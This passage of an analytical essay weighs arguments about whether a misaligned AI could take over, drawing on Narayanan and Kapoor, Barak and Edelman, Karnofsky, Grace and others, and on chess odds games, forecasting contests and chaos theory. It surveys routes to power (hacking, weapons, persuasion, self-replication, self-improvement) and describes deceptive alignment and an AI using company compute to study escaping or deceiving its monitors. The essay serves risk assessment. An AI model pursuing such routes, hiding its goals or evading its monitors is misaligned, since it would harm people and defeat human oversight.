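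The military example is the most important because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it means their argument does not cover access to weapons, the kind of access that would help a takeover most.

"AI as Normal Technology" has stronger evidence for slow adoption in civilian life, though some of it is now old. The paper reports that, among about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime, most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. It also cites an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that this use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

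Slow average adoption of AI may not offer much protection, because an AI needs access only to particular systems. Software companies have adopted AI much faster than hospitals, and oliviahelens reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. An AI that writes the programs other organisations run might reach many of them indirectly, including those that have adopted AI very cautiously.

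Narayanan himself seems to expect extensive delegation eventually. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him as saying that AI will take over most of the decision-making of a chief executive like Tim Cook. If that happens, AI would face much looser limits on access than it does today, and keeping control would depend on how well people could oversee its decisions.

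### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They wrote that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also said that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't "even seem particularly hard". In a footnote, they added that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement by automating the research that makes AI better.

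By July 2026 the footnote had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a major machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

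*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation in November whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. The organisation has already asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his co-founders now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They want resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, to become the central part.

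These changes are mostly in emphasis, but one affects the argument. If the important limits are outside the AI, a sudden rise in its ability should make little difference to them. But Narayanan makes the framework conditional on no such rise, which allows that enough capability might overcome the limits. His disagreement with Bostrom is then partly about how fast AI will improve.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

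Even an AI with broad access would need a plan. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a system that is far better than all of today's humans in many fields and can pursue plans lasting years. They doubt that its plans would be much better than those of people with good AI tools.

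The argument starts with a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as making a company more valuable over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal that might involve setting up many companies, winning election campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories.

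Barak and Edelman then claim that intelligence brings diminishing returns as the time horizon gets longer. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule does but can hardly beat the seasonal average for a day several months away. If business and politics work similarly, an AI's biggest lead would be in engineering and its smallest in strategy. As evidence, they note that Swedish chief executives and politicians score lower on cognitive tests than doctors do.

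Barak and Edelman consider a contest between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI that has only short-term goals. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have superb engineers, so the second firm has an advantage only if its chief executive is much better at strategy, which is where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least.

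They apply this to Bostrom's superpowers. Hacking, technological research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and people could use AI for all three. Improving intelligence may depend more on buying computers than on clever redesign. They are sceptical about social manipulation, noting that a person's greater intelligence doesn't make it easy to talk a dog out of a bone. They think the AI's lead in strategy, the remaining superpower, would be small.

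Training an AI to carry out long plans may also be hard. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gets a reward for success. Barak and Edelman point out that if each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk at each step, a system would complete 20 steps about 36% of the time, but 200 steps only about once in 28,500 attempts. An AI can't practice a coup the way a chess program practices chess, by playing millions of games and going back to any position.

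In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it much more, and AI agents now carry out long programming tasks. But developers can still test whether a program works, so most of these tasks remain short-term in Barak and Edelman's terms.

One commenter objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that most fail isn't enough. Another denied that scientists have short-term goals. Richard Hamilton, for instance, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman used it to complete a proof. If good science requires that kind of planning, developers who want AI scientists will have to build long-term planners.

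An AI might manage without a long plan by correcting its course as it went, as a thermostat does. The decisive part of its plan could also be short. If an AI could disable a country's communications and power within an hour, the difficulty of predicting the next decade would not prevent the attack.

The replies above don't address the AI tools that humans would have on their side, which may be the most doubtful part of the argument. A comment under Barak and Edelman's essay on the Alignment Forum suggests the possibility of *deceptive alignment*. An AI that somehow acquired a long-term goal in training would have a reason to perform well on every short task, because otherwise training might change its goal. From outside, it would look just like the harmless tools that Barak and Edelman want people to rely on. Its owners might then rely on it for help while it was working against them.

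A similar difficulty arises for Narayanan and Kapoor, who see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. oliviahelens calls this true by construction, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. Teams of people and computers once beat computers alone at chess, but by about 2013 the people no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess depends on fast calculation, unlike most real work. oliviahelens's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where AI far surpassed people for reasons other than speed.

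Narayanan and Kapoor do make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. There is some evidence against the forecasting prediction. oliviahelens cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI models had already overtaken the median member of the public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. If the trend continued, AI would match the best forecasters by mid-2027. It would still have to do clearly better than them to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

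On persuasion, oliviahelens cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised tests of that kind. oliviahelens also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, where people's lives were at stake. These cases suggest that AI can do terrible harm to vulnerable people, but not that it could persuade a general to hand over an army.

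If Barak and Edelman are right that neither side can plan much better than the other, the outcome would depend largely on who has more resources. That favours people as long as they own the factories and computers and run the armies, but their advantage would shrink as they handed these over to AI.

### The harm that sceptics still expect

None of these writers thinks AI is safe. Barak and Edelman expect people to use it for war, manipulation and repression, and note that Stalin, Kim Jong-un and Putin have all controlled nuclear weapons. They predict that conflict will continue much as before, with better technology on every side and no single system dominating.

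Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They attribute these to people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and consider them extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also say that if a single AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a malfunction could destroy data on a catastrophic scale without any hostile intent.

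They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. oliviahelens thinks nuclear war is a closer comparison, because the outcome depends on billions of future choices that nobody can measure in advance. Either way, calling the risk speculative doesn't make it negligible, and astronomers took the asteroid seriously while they were still uncertain.

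Human misuse can also give a misaligned AI power. A ruler who wanted to stay in power might give AI control of the police cameras, the payment system and part of the army, because machines don't refuse orders or join protests. At first, the ruler would be causing the harm. But if the AI turned out to be misaligned, it would already have the access and authority that sceptics say intelligence cannot provide.

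## How much advantage extra intelligence gives

At the start of a conflict with a misaligned AI, people would hold nearly all the money, land and weapons. Whether the AI could still win depends on its *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more an agent achieves with the same resources as its ability increases. High returns would let an AI make up for having almost nothing by being cleverer, but with low returns, even a vastly cleverer AI would mostly have to wait for people to give it resources.

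Yudkowsky and Soares's view depends on extra intelligence giving a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman's depends on the advantage being small, at least in strategy. Karnofsky's argument depends much less on the size of this advantage, because the AIs he describes rely on their large numbers.

### What holds a clever agent back

Economists use "returns" for what a business gains by adding more of one thing, such as workers or land. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, applies the idea to intelligence and gives the example of an air force, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that could limit a very intelligent AI in the same way:

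- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and people take time to answer messages.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not do much better.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and governments.
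- Physical laws are fixed. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei was writing about how quickly a well-behaved AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. The human constraints would affect a misaligned AI differently. It could skip a clinical trial, forge a permit or bribe an inspector, which a well-behaved AI would refuse to do. But it would also face people trying to stop it.

Most of these limits weaken over time. Physicists can build a bigger accelerator, and biologists can find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Amodei expects AI to find more and more ways around the obstacles, though never around physical law. A reader in the discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further, doubting that anyone can be confident that most of the obstacles can't be bypassed. That is a fair point about what AI could do over decades,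 but a misaligned AI that people might discover and shut down within months has less time to find ways around them.

Amodei thinks extra intelligence already helps a lot in some kinds of work. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer biologist might have seen this much sooner.

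Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the gap between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". There is a lot of headroom in mental arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads, but hardly any in fork design, because forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. A small lead over the best human also matters more in some fields than in others. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9, that is the limit for humanity as a whole, so an AI only slightly better than them could outdo everyone by solving a level 10 problem. Building an aircraft carrier depends on the combined work of thousands of people, so being slightly better than the best engineer would make little difference.

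A small lead can also be worth a lot in a contest where the better side takes the whole prize. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that people who expect AI to be weak overlook these "nonlinear returns to small intelligence advantages". A player who wins 55% of single games against an opponent has about an 84% chance of winning a match of 101 games, and a better than 99.9% chance over 1,001 games. An AI with a slight edge would therefore gain a great deal from thousands of small contests, such as share trades or attempts to break into servers, but very little if it had to stake everything on one attempt. But its opponents may learn from each round. Grace describes a possible future in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, although Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for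 AI to outperform people.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument that extra intelligence gives a large advantage compares people with chimpanzees. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity vastly more power. A similar increase might give an AI as large an advantage over people as people have over chimpanzees.

Davis (2014) objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that Bostrom considers only the last step in brain growth, the one that produced humans. Brains had already grown far more over the long evolution before that, without giving any animal comparable power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made, such as that a superintelligence would be virtually omnipotent. That may be so, but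 the objection about brain growth doesn't depend on omnipotence. It leaves the argument with one step that brought great power and a long series that didn't, which is a poor basis for predicting what the next would bring.

The timing of humanity's rise to power also doesn't fit the idea that intelligence caused it. The writer David Chapman points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from a rise in innate intelligence. Chapman thinks the cause was culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation passes to the next.

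"No more powerful" is an exaggeration. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* notes that Stone Age people spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees did not. Another replies that stone tools, clothing and fire were enough to do this. But people learned to make those things from one another, so even this early success owed a lot to culture.

Grace illustrates the point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in present-day America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because he lives among people who have accumulated one another's discoveries and use banks and the internet to work together. Grace writes that without all that, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

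If culture explains most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees, that advantage gives little reason to expect that a slightly cleverer AI would dominate people. But the AI might still be powerful, because an AI trained on human writing inherits much of that culture and starts out closer to Bob than to Alice. Grace's best guess is that AIs would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* suggests that if humans became powerful by passing on knowledge well, AIs that store, send and retrieve it even better might become more powerful still. But according to a comment in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another online discussion, the big difference may be between passing on knowledge and hardly doing so at all, in which case doing it better would matter much less.

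Chimpanzees also never got to use human culture, whereas people could use much of what AIs discovered. Grace expects moderately superhuman AIs to add to the knowledge and technology that everyone shares, because their owners would sell their work. Anyone could then buy a new drug or a faster chip that the AIs developed. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology on sale, not technology that is twice as good.

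To gain an advantage like the one humans have over chimpanzees, AIs would have to build a body of knowledge that people couldn't use. A single AI slightly smarter than a person could hardly do this. Millions of AIs might, especially if they did most of the world's research and people could no longer follow it.

### Intelligence and high office

Differences among people are easier to measure than differences between species. Patel's argument that the cleverest people don't hold the most power relied on a few famous rulers. There is much better evidence from Sweden, where for decades nearly every man took two days of military tests at about 18. These included a test of reasoning and an interview in which a psychologist rated qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Economists have since matched the scores to the men's later careers.

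*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The typical head of a large company, with assets above about $1.3 billion, had a higher reasoning score than 83% of men and a better rating from a psychologist than 92%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for reasoning.

Good scores were also far from enough to get the job. Adams and colleagues combined the reasoning score, the psychologist's rating and height into one measure. Managers who beat the typical large-company head on it but never ran a large company in those years outnumbered large-company heads by more than 100 to one. The three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company heads earned. Reasoning scores predicted who became a chief executive better than height did,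 so Patel's suspicion that power is linked to height even more than to intelligence doesn't hold for this group. An extra centimetre of height was still worth about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

The results for politicians are similar. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the reasoning test (equivalent to about 10 IQ points), and members of parliament 0.84 (about 13 points). Barak and Edelman noted that doctors scored higher still. Elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so family background explains only a small part of their lead.

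As a rough estimate, suppose the intelligence scores of Swedish members of parliament are spread as widely as everyone else's, but around a higher average. A man two standard deviations above the population average, in about the top 2%, would then be roughly five times as likely to enter parliament as an average man. His chances would still be tiny, because the parliament has only 349 seats.

Judging by these figures, extra intelligence gives a real but modest advantage. They may understate its value, since many of the most able men went into medicine or research and never ran for office. The psychologists' ratings also covered social abilities that an AI might learn. And winning an election in a stable democracy is very different from seizing power.

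A more basic doubt is whether people differ enough for us to learn anything from such data about a mind far outside the human range. Grace thinks they do, at least in some skills. About 2,000 rating points separate the best human chess players from the worst. That is a very large range, since a player with a 400-point lead scores about 91% against an opponent. Estimates of the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random run from 400 to 2,800 points. The human range may therefore be as wide as the whole range below it.

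### Giving up pieces at chess

Chess also has players far above the human range, so it can be used to test how much skill can do against greater resources. In these tests, the stronger player starts with a piece missing, which chess players call "odds". The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have trained versions of it specifically for such games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an early success. Playing without a knight, the program won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two. A forum thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), covers three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players.

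In a later challenge, the program started without its queen and its opponents started without one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), the program scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games, so the organiser allowed them more time. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only one player, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead.

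| Opponent | What the program gave up | Time for each player | Score, program first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenderman | a knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Nakamura | a knight | a few minutes (blitz) | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | a rook | a few minutes (blitz) | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | the queen | a minute or two (bullet) | drawn match |
| Xiong | the queen, for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

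A grandmaster normally needs far less than an extra knight or rook to win, so this is strong evidence that skill can replace material. But even a player without a queen still has 77% of their material. On the scale that beginners learn, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9, so a full set apart from the king is worth 39 points, and 30 remain without the queen.

The beginners' values fit the end of a game better than the beginning. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that starting without a rook is a handicap of about 4 pawns, and starting without a queen about 8. Either way, the program keeps more than three-quarters of its material, whereas an AI on its developer's servers would begin with close to none of humanity's resources. The chess results make it plausible that a superintelligence could beat a moderately stronger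 opponent, for example if it already ran a third of the economy, but they give much less support to the idea that it could win starting from nothing.

Most of these games were also very fast, and people make more mistakes when they are short of time. A government would have weeks to think during a slow takeover, but might have only minutes during a cyberattack.

According to a commenter in the thread on Nakamura's matches, the program wins from so far behind by playing the move most likely to trick its opponent, which isn't always the strongest move, and by avoiding exchanges of pieces. This works very well against people, who eventually fall for a trick, but probably less well against other chess programs. If the same is true outside chess, much of an AI's ability to overcome a lack of resources would come from exploiting human error. People would then be much harder to beat if they had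 reliable AI advisers that were on their side.

### Forecasting contests

An AI that wanted power would also need to predict what people and governments would do, and forecasting contests test that ability fairly directly. The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines, and no AI had won it until September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as the news agency AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

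*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

AI caught up with the professional team very quickly, then did not pull ahead for two seasons. The best forecasters may already know most of what anyone can know about the next few months, in which case greater intelligence would add little. Or AI may have been level only briefly, on its way to overtaking the team. Two seasons are too few to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting, and so far they are right, but by a much smaller margin than a year ago.

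### Why prediction runs out

Chaos theory gives reason to expect a limit on how accurate some forecasts can be. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, so that "nothing would be uncertain". In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson reply that such a mind would need perfect measurements. In a *chaotic* system, any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess.

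Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.01°C, the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 10°C. After ten days the error is:

0.01°C × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10°C

So the forecast lasts ten days, which is also roughly as far ahead as real weather simulations can predict. To make it last 20 days, the forecaster would have to start with an error about 1,000 times smaller. For 30 days, the error would have to be about a million times smaller, or 0.00000001°C, which is a billionth of the 10°C limit. According to Heninger and Johnson, the most precise measurement ever made is of the electron's magnetism, and it has nine significant digits. The forecaster would need similar precision throughout the atmosphere.

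In general, a forecast lasts for the error's doubling time multiplied by log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error). Because of the logarithm, measurements a million times more precise make the forecast in this example only three times as long. Intelligence can improve the calculations and the instruments, but quantum effects leave some uncertainty that no instrument can remove.

It's less clear how far this applies to people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is still partly an open question whether the whole brain does. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control someone precisely for long. One commenter objects that people are easy to manipulate anyway, and that many manipulators succeed without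 superintelligence.

Averages can also be predictable when individual events are not. An AI may have no idea which employee will open an infected email but be fairly sure that somebody in a company of 10,000 will.

Other commenters say that good plans avoid depending on forecasts. An expert pinball player, like the thermostat in the earlier example, keeps correcting the ball's path instead of calculating all of it in advance, so the ball stays where the flippers can control it. This is a good reply for an agent that can keep intervening, but one participant in the discussion points out that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. Opponents who react faster can cancel out its interventions, or make themselves unpredictable by basing some decisions on chance. A misaligned AI in hiding would often have this weakness, because it might give itself away each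 time it checked or corrected its plan.

### Which routes to power need a long forecast

Breaking into computers requires almost no long-range prediction. The AI sees at once whether an attempt has worked and can usually try another if it hasn't. The same is true of copying itself to new machines and of earning money through ordinary paid work. A small advantage in any of these tasks adds up over many attempts.

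A sudden attack on a country's power and communications needs a precise plan covering a few hours. Using the attack to take control is harder, because the AI would have to foresee what frightened people and foreign governments would do over the following weeks. Similarly, an AI that used biological weapons to gain power would need to predict how the survivors would respond, while an attacker who only wanted mass death would not.

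Karnofsky's patient AI has to think years ahead, but its forecast can be rough. It needs companies and governments in general to keep giving AI more work because AI is cheap and useful, no matter which of them do so first. Its main risk is a political reaction against AI that it fails to foresee.

Some routes do require precise long-term forecasts. Winning elections in several countries, guiding one particular general towards a coup, and hiding a weapons factory until it is finished all depend on what specific people will do years later. If one of those people reports the AI, it may not get a second attempt. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long plans apply most strongly to these routes.

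Inventing a new weapon falls somewhere in between. The AI wouldn't have to predict any particular person's behaviour, and it could learn from each test whether it was making progress, but materials and equipment would limit how fast it could run the tests.

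## Whether AI must first do science at the scale of a research team

An AI can break into computers or earn money using what people already know, but to make a new kind of weapon it has to discover something first, which may take a lot of trial and error. *Team-scale science* is original research that takes a group of experts months or years, including any experiments. It corresponds roughly to the second row of the scale of capability, a research group with a year to spend on one problem.

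If a misaligned AI can't cause a catastrophe without first doing science at the scale of a research team, AI's failures at research are reassuring, and people can watch for when they stop. But whether such research is necessary is a separate question for large-scale harm, for takeover and for extinction. The order of events also matters, because an AI that took over with existing technology could do whatever research it needed afterwards.

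### Routes that avoid new science

Existing weapons are enough for large-scale harm. An AI that controlled nuclear missiles would need no new physics, and using a known pathogen would take laboratory skill but no new discovery. Either might kill tens of millions of people. But either would probably leave survivors with working governments somewhere, so neither would amount to a takeover unless armies had already put most of their equipment under AI control.

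Attacks on infrastructure could also cause large-scale harm, but hardly anything worse, because a long blackout would threaten the AI's own computers. Money makes every other route easier by paying for machines, laboratories and helpers, though it harms nobody directly.

Persuasion could go further if it includes bribery, blackmail and being useful to people. If enough officials, managers and soldiers obeyed an AI, it would not need new technology to cause a catastrophe. The doubts about this route concern whether people would go along with it, and more science would not settle them.

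A misaligned AI could also benefit from discoveries it didn't make alone. Suppose a government laboratory uses thousands of AI copies, human scientists and expensive equipment to develop a new weapon. An AI that steals the design, or already runs the laboratory's computers, gets the weapon without needing a secret research programme of its own.

### Routes that depend on it

New weapons could lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on what the AI invented. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society could cope with very rapid progress, lists bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and technologies nobody has yet anticipated. Some of these need much more research than others. Better software for existing drones might take only a few good engineers, while a weapon based on new biology would probably take a long series of experiments.

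Machines that can build copies of themselves would free an AI from depending on human workers. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes a 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center about starting a self-replicating industry on the Moon. The plan needs between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The first machines would be about as advanced as those of the 1700s, and each of six generations would build a better one. Electronics for the early generations would be imported, and the process would take a few decades. An AI on Earth would have mines, roads and spare parts from the start, so it could presumably go faster. But the plan suggests that self-replication would take a long engineering programme rather than a single invention.

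An AI could take over without such machines, because people could keep doing the physical work under its rule. If people went extinct, it would need these machines, or something similar, to repair its power stations so that it could keep running.

Better AI does no damage by itself, but it could lead to every other capability.

| Route | Needs team-scale science? | How far it could go |
| --- | --- | --- |
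| Existing weapons | no | large-scale harm, or takeover if AI already runs most armies |
| Attacks on infrastructure | no | large-scale harm |
| Money | no | no direct harm, but it helps with every other route |
| Persuasion, payment and trust | no | takeover |
| New weapons | usually | any of the three outcomes |
| Self-replicating machines | yes | takeover, or an extinction that the AI survives |
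| Better AI | yes | no direct harm, but it could lead to any of the three |

### Karnofsky's case for putting research first

In 2022 Karnofsky argued that human-level AIs could defeat humanity mostly without new inventions. But in the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, he described research as central to the danger. He called it "the human superpower" because people rule over other animals by inventing weapons and tools.

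Karnofsky also considered three advantages that can decide long conflicts between countries: having more resources, defending one's own territory, and having better technology. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources and would be defending. He could think of little besides better technology that would let the AIs win anyway. For example, a tiny force with guns can successfully attack a large one that has none.

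Karnofsky comes close to saying outright that an AI takeover requires AIs that can do science at the scale of a research team. He finds it "very hard to imagine AIs taking over the world" as long as they can't match a good human research team, even when given plenty of help and resources.

The comparison with war leaves out power that people hand over voluntarily. Karnofsky himself describes a patient AI that waits until it runs most organisations, which would give it the resources before any conflict began. Research on AI would still play a part in the meantime, but people would request and fund it.

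Karnofsky ranks other skills lower because adding more minds seems to improve them less. He would expect a million more scientists to speed up a field's progress a lot, but a million more experts in persuading voters to achieve very little. He reasons that campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion and mostly learn to stress the issues on which voters agree with them. He makes an exception for AI companions, which might win human allies through long relationships.

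Karnofsky finds cyberattacks the least convincing of the four kinds of AI risk that companies and legislators usually list. When hackers have shut down critical infrastructure remotely, engineers have usually restarted it by hand within hours, and people with guns have done far more damage. He calls Russia's results against Ukraine "pretty underwhelming". He and his collaborators did construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack, but these required an AI that could replace a whole team with many different skills. He suspects that an AI capable of that would pose worse threats. Defenders could also disconnect machines from the internet or return to the slower payment checks of 1990, measures they avoid now only because they are inconvenient.

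This record comes from attackers who hit a few targets at a time. An AI with many copies might hit thousands on one day, and engineers who can restart one water plant in an afternoon would take far longer to restart thousands. Karnofsky's evidence is still a good reason to doubt that cyberattacks alone would lead to takeover, but he acknowledges that most of his reassurances about hacking don't apply to biological weapons.

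### Research on AI as the gateway

Karnofsky pays special attention to research on AI itself, partly as a warning sign. He thinks AIs that fail at it will probably fail at other research too. It is also easier to observe than most skills, because AI companies try to use AI in their own research every day. To find out whether AI can do robotics research, somebody would have to organise teams of AIs, give them equipment and try hard to make them succeed, and Karnofsky knew of nobody doing this.

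Karnofsky's other reason is that an AI that improves AI might produce a better researcher, which then improves AI further, as in Bostrom's second phase. This could happen even if AI were good at nothing else. He calls the result a *capabilities explosion*. Hacking, weapons research and even mass manipulation could then become serious threats before people had time to react. If AIs matched human researchers one for one, he estimates about a 50% chance that the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much progress as several earlier years.

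*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a threshold, following a workshop with 20 experts. AI agents cross it if they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This might be enough to begin a takeover, but it is well short of extinction.

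Clymer and colleagues call their account of rapid self-improvement speculative and say that AI may never cross this threshold. If it did, an AI that escaped onto the internet could be like a "ticking time bomb", harmless at first but extremely dangerous after months or years of improving itself. But the limit on computation is 100 times that of a leading training run, and an escaped AI could hardly rent anything close to that much without somebody noticing.

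The same work would be much easier inside an AI company. Developers already want AI to do their research, so they provide the chips and data and pay the staff who keep the machines running. A misaligned AI could rely on this support for most of its work, and would need to hide only what it did for its own purposes. Clymer and colleagues describe how it might use computing time meant for approved experiments to study how to escape or deceive its monitors. It would also risk building an improved successor that did not share its goals.

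A more capable AI might still lack some of what it needed to cause a catastrophe. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, because researchers can advance these by reasoning or simulation. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, would speed up less. An AI could therefore become superhuman at hacking and planning well before it had a new weapon.

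Even so, the paper expects AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that world research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Manhattan Project would have started three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that pace, governments would have hardly any time to respond to a misaligned AI, even if they could have handled each invention on its own.

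### What could hold AI research back

The main objection is that AI research needs computers as well as ideas. Karnofsky imagines a company that copies its few dozen best researchers a million times. Sceptics expect little to change, because the company still has to test ideas and train models on the chips it already owns. Karnofsky replies that companies clearly value good researchers, since Meta has made enormous offers to hire a few. A company with so many researchers would also look for ideas that need little computing power to test.

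Meta's offers show that one more excellent researcher is worth a lot, but it doesn't follow that the millionth is. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If 1,000 researchers shared them equally, each would have 1,700, and an experiment that takes 3,000 hours on one chip would take under two hours. If a million researchers shared them, each would have fewer than two, and the same experiment would take more than ten weeks. Running the AI researchers themselves would also take some of those chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

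Progress in AI also comes partly from buying more chips, which better ideas can't replace immediately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation in leading training runs grows about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after training add another factor of three, by Anthropic's informal estimate. The yearly gain is then:

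4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40 times

If AI doubled the pace of both kinds of software improvement while the supply of chips grew as before, the gain would be:

4.5 × 3² × 3² ≈ 365 times

Doubling the speed of the research would make AI as a whole improve only about 60% faster, so that one year would bring as much progress as 1.6 years used to. A tenfold speed-up in the research would still far outweigh any such drag.

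Tasks that AI can't do may be a tighter limit. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instant programming would at most double the output. Researchers might reduce this limit by changing how they work, for example by testing many rough ideas instead of thinking hard about a few, but that helps only if the extra ideas are reasonably good.

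Discoveries also tend to get harder over time. Galileo could learn basic physics by rolling balls down a slope, whereas physicists today need giant colliders. Karnofsky accepts that research output per person has fallen for this reason in nearly every field he has looked at, but he expects AI to add so many researchers that total progress would still speed up. His argument seems more convincing for software than for physics, where a million more theorists would still have to wait for collider results. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is among those who doubt that AI will improve itself so fast (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026).

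### AI's results in theory

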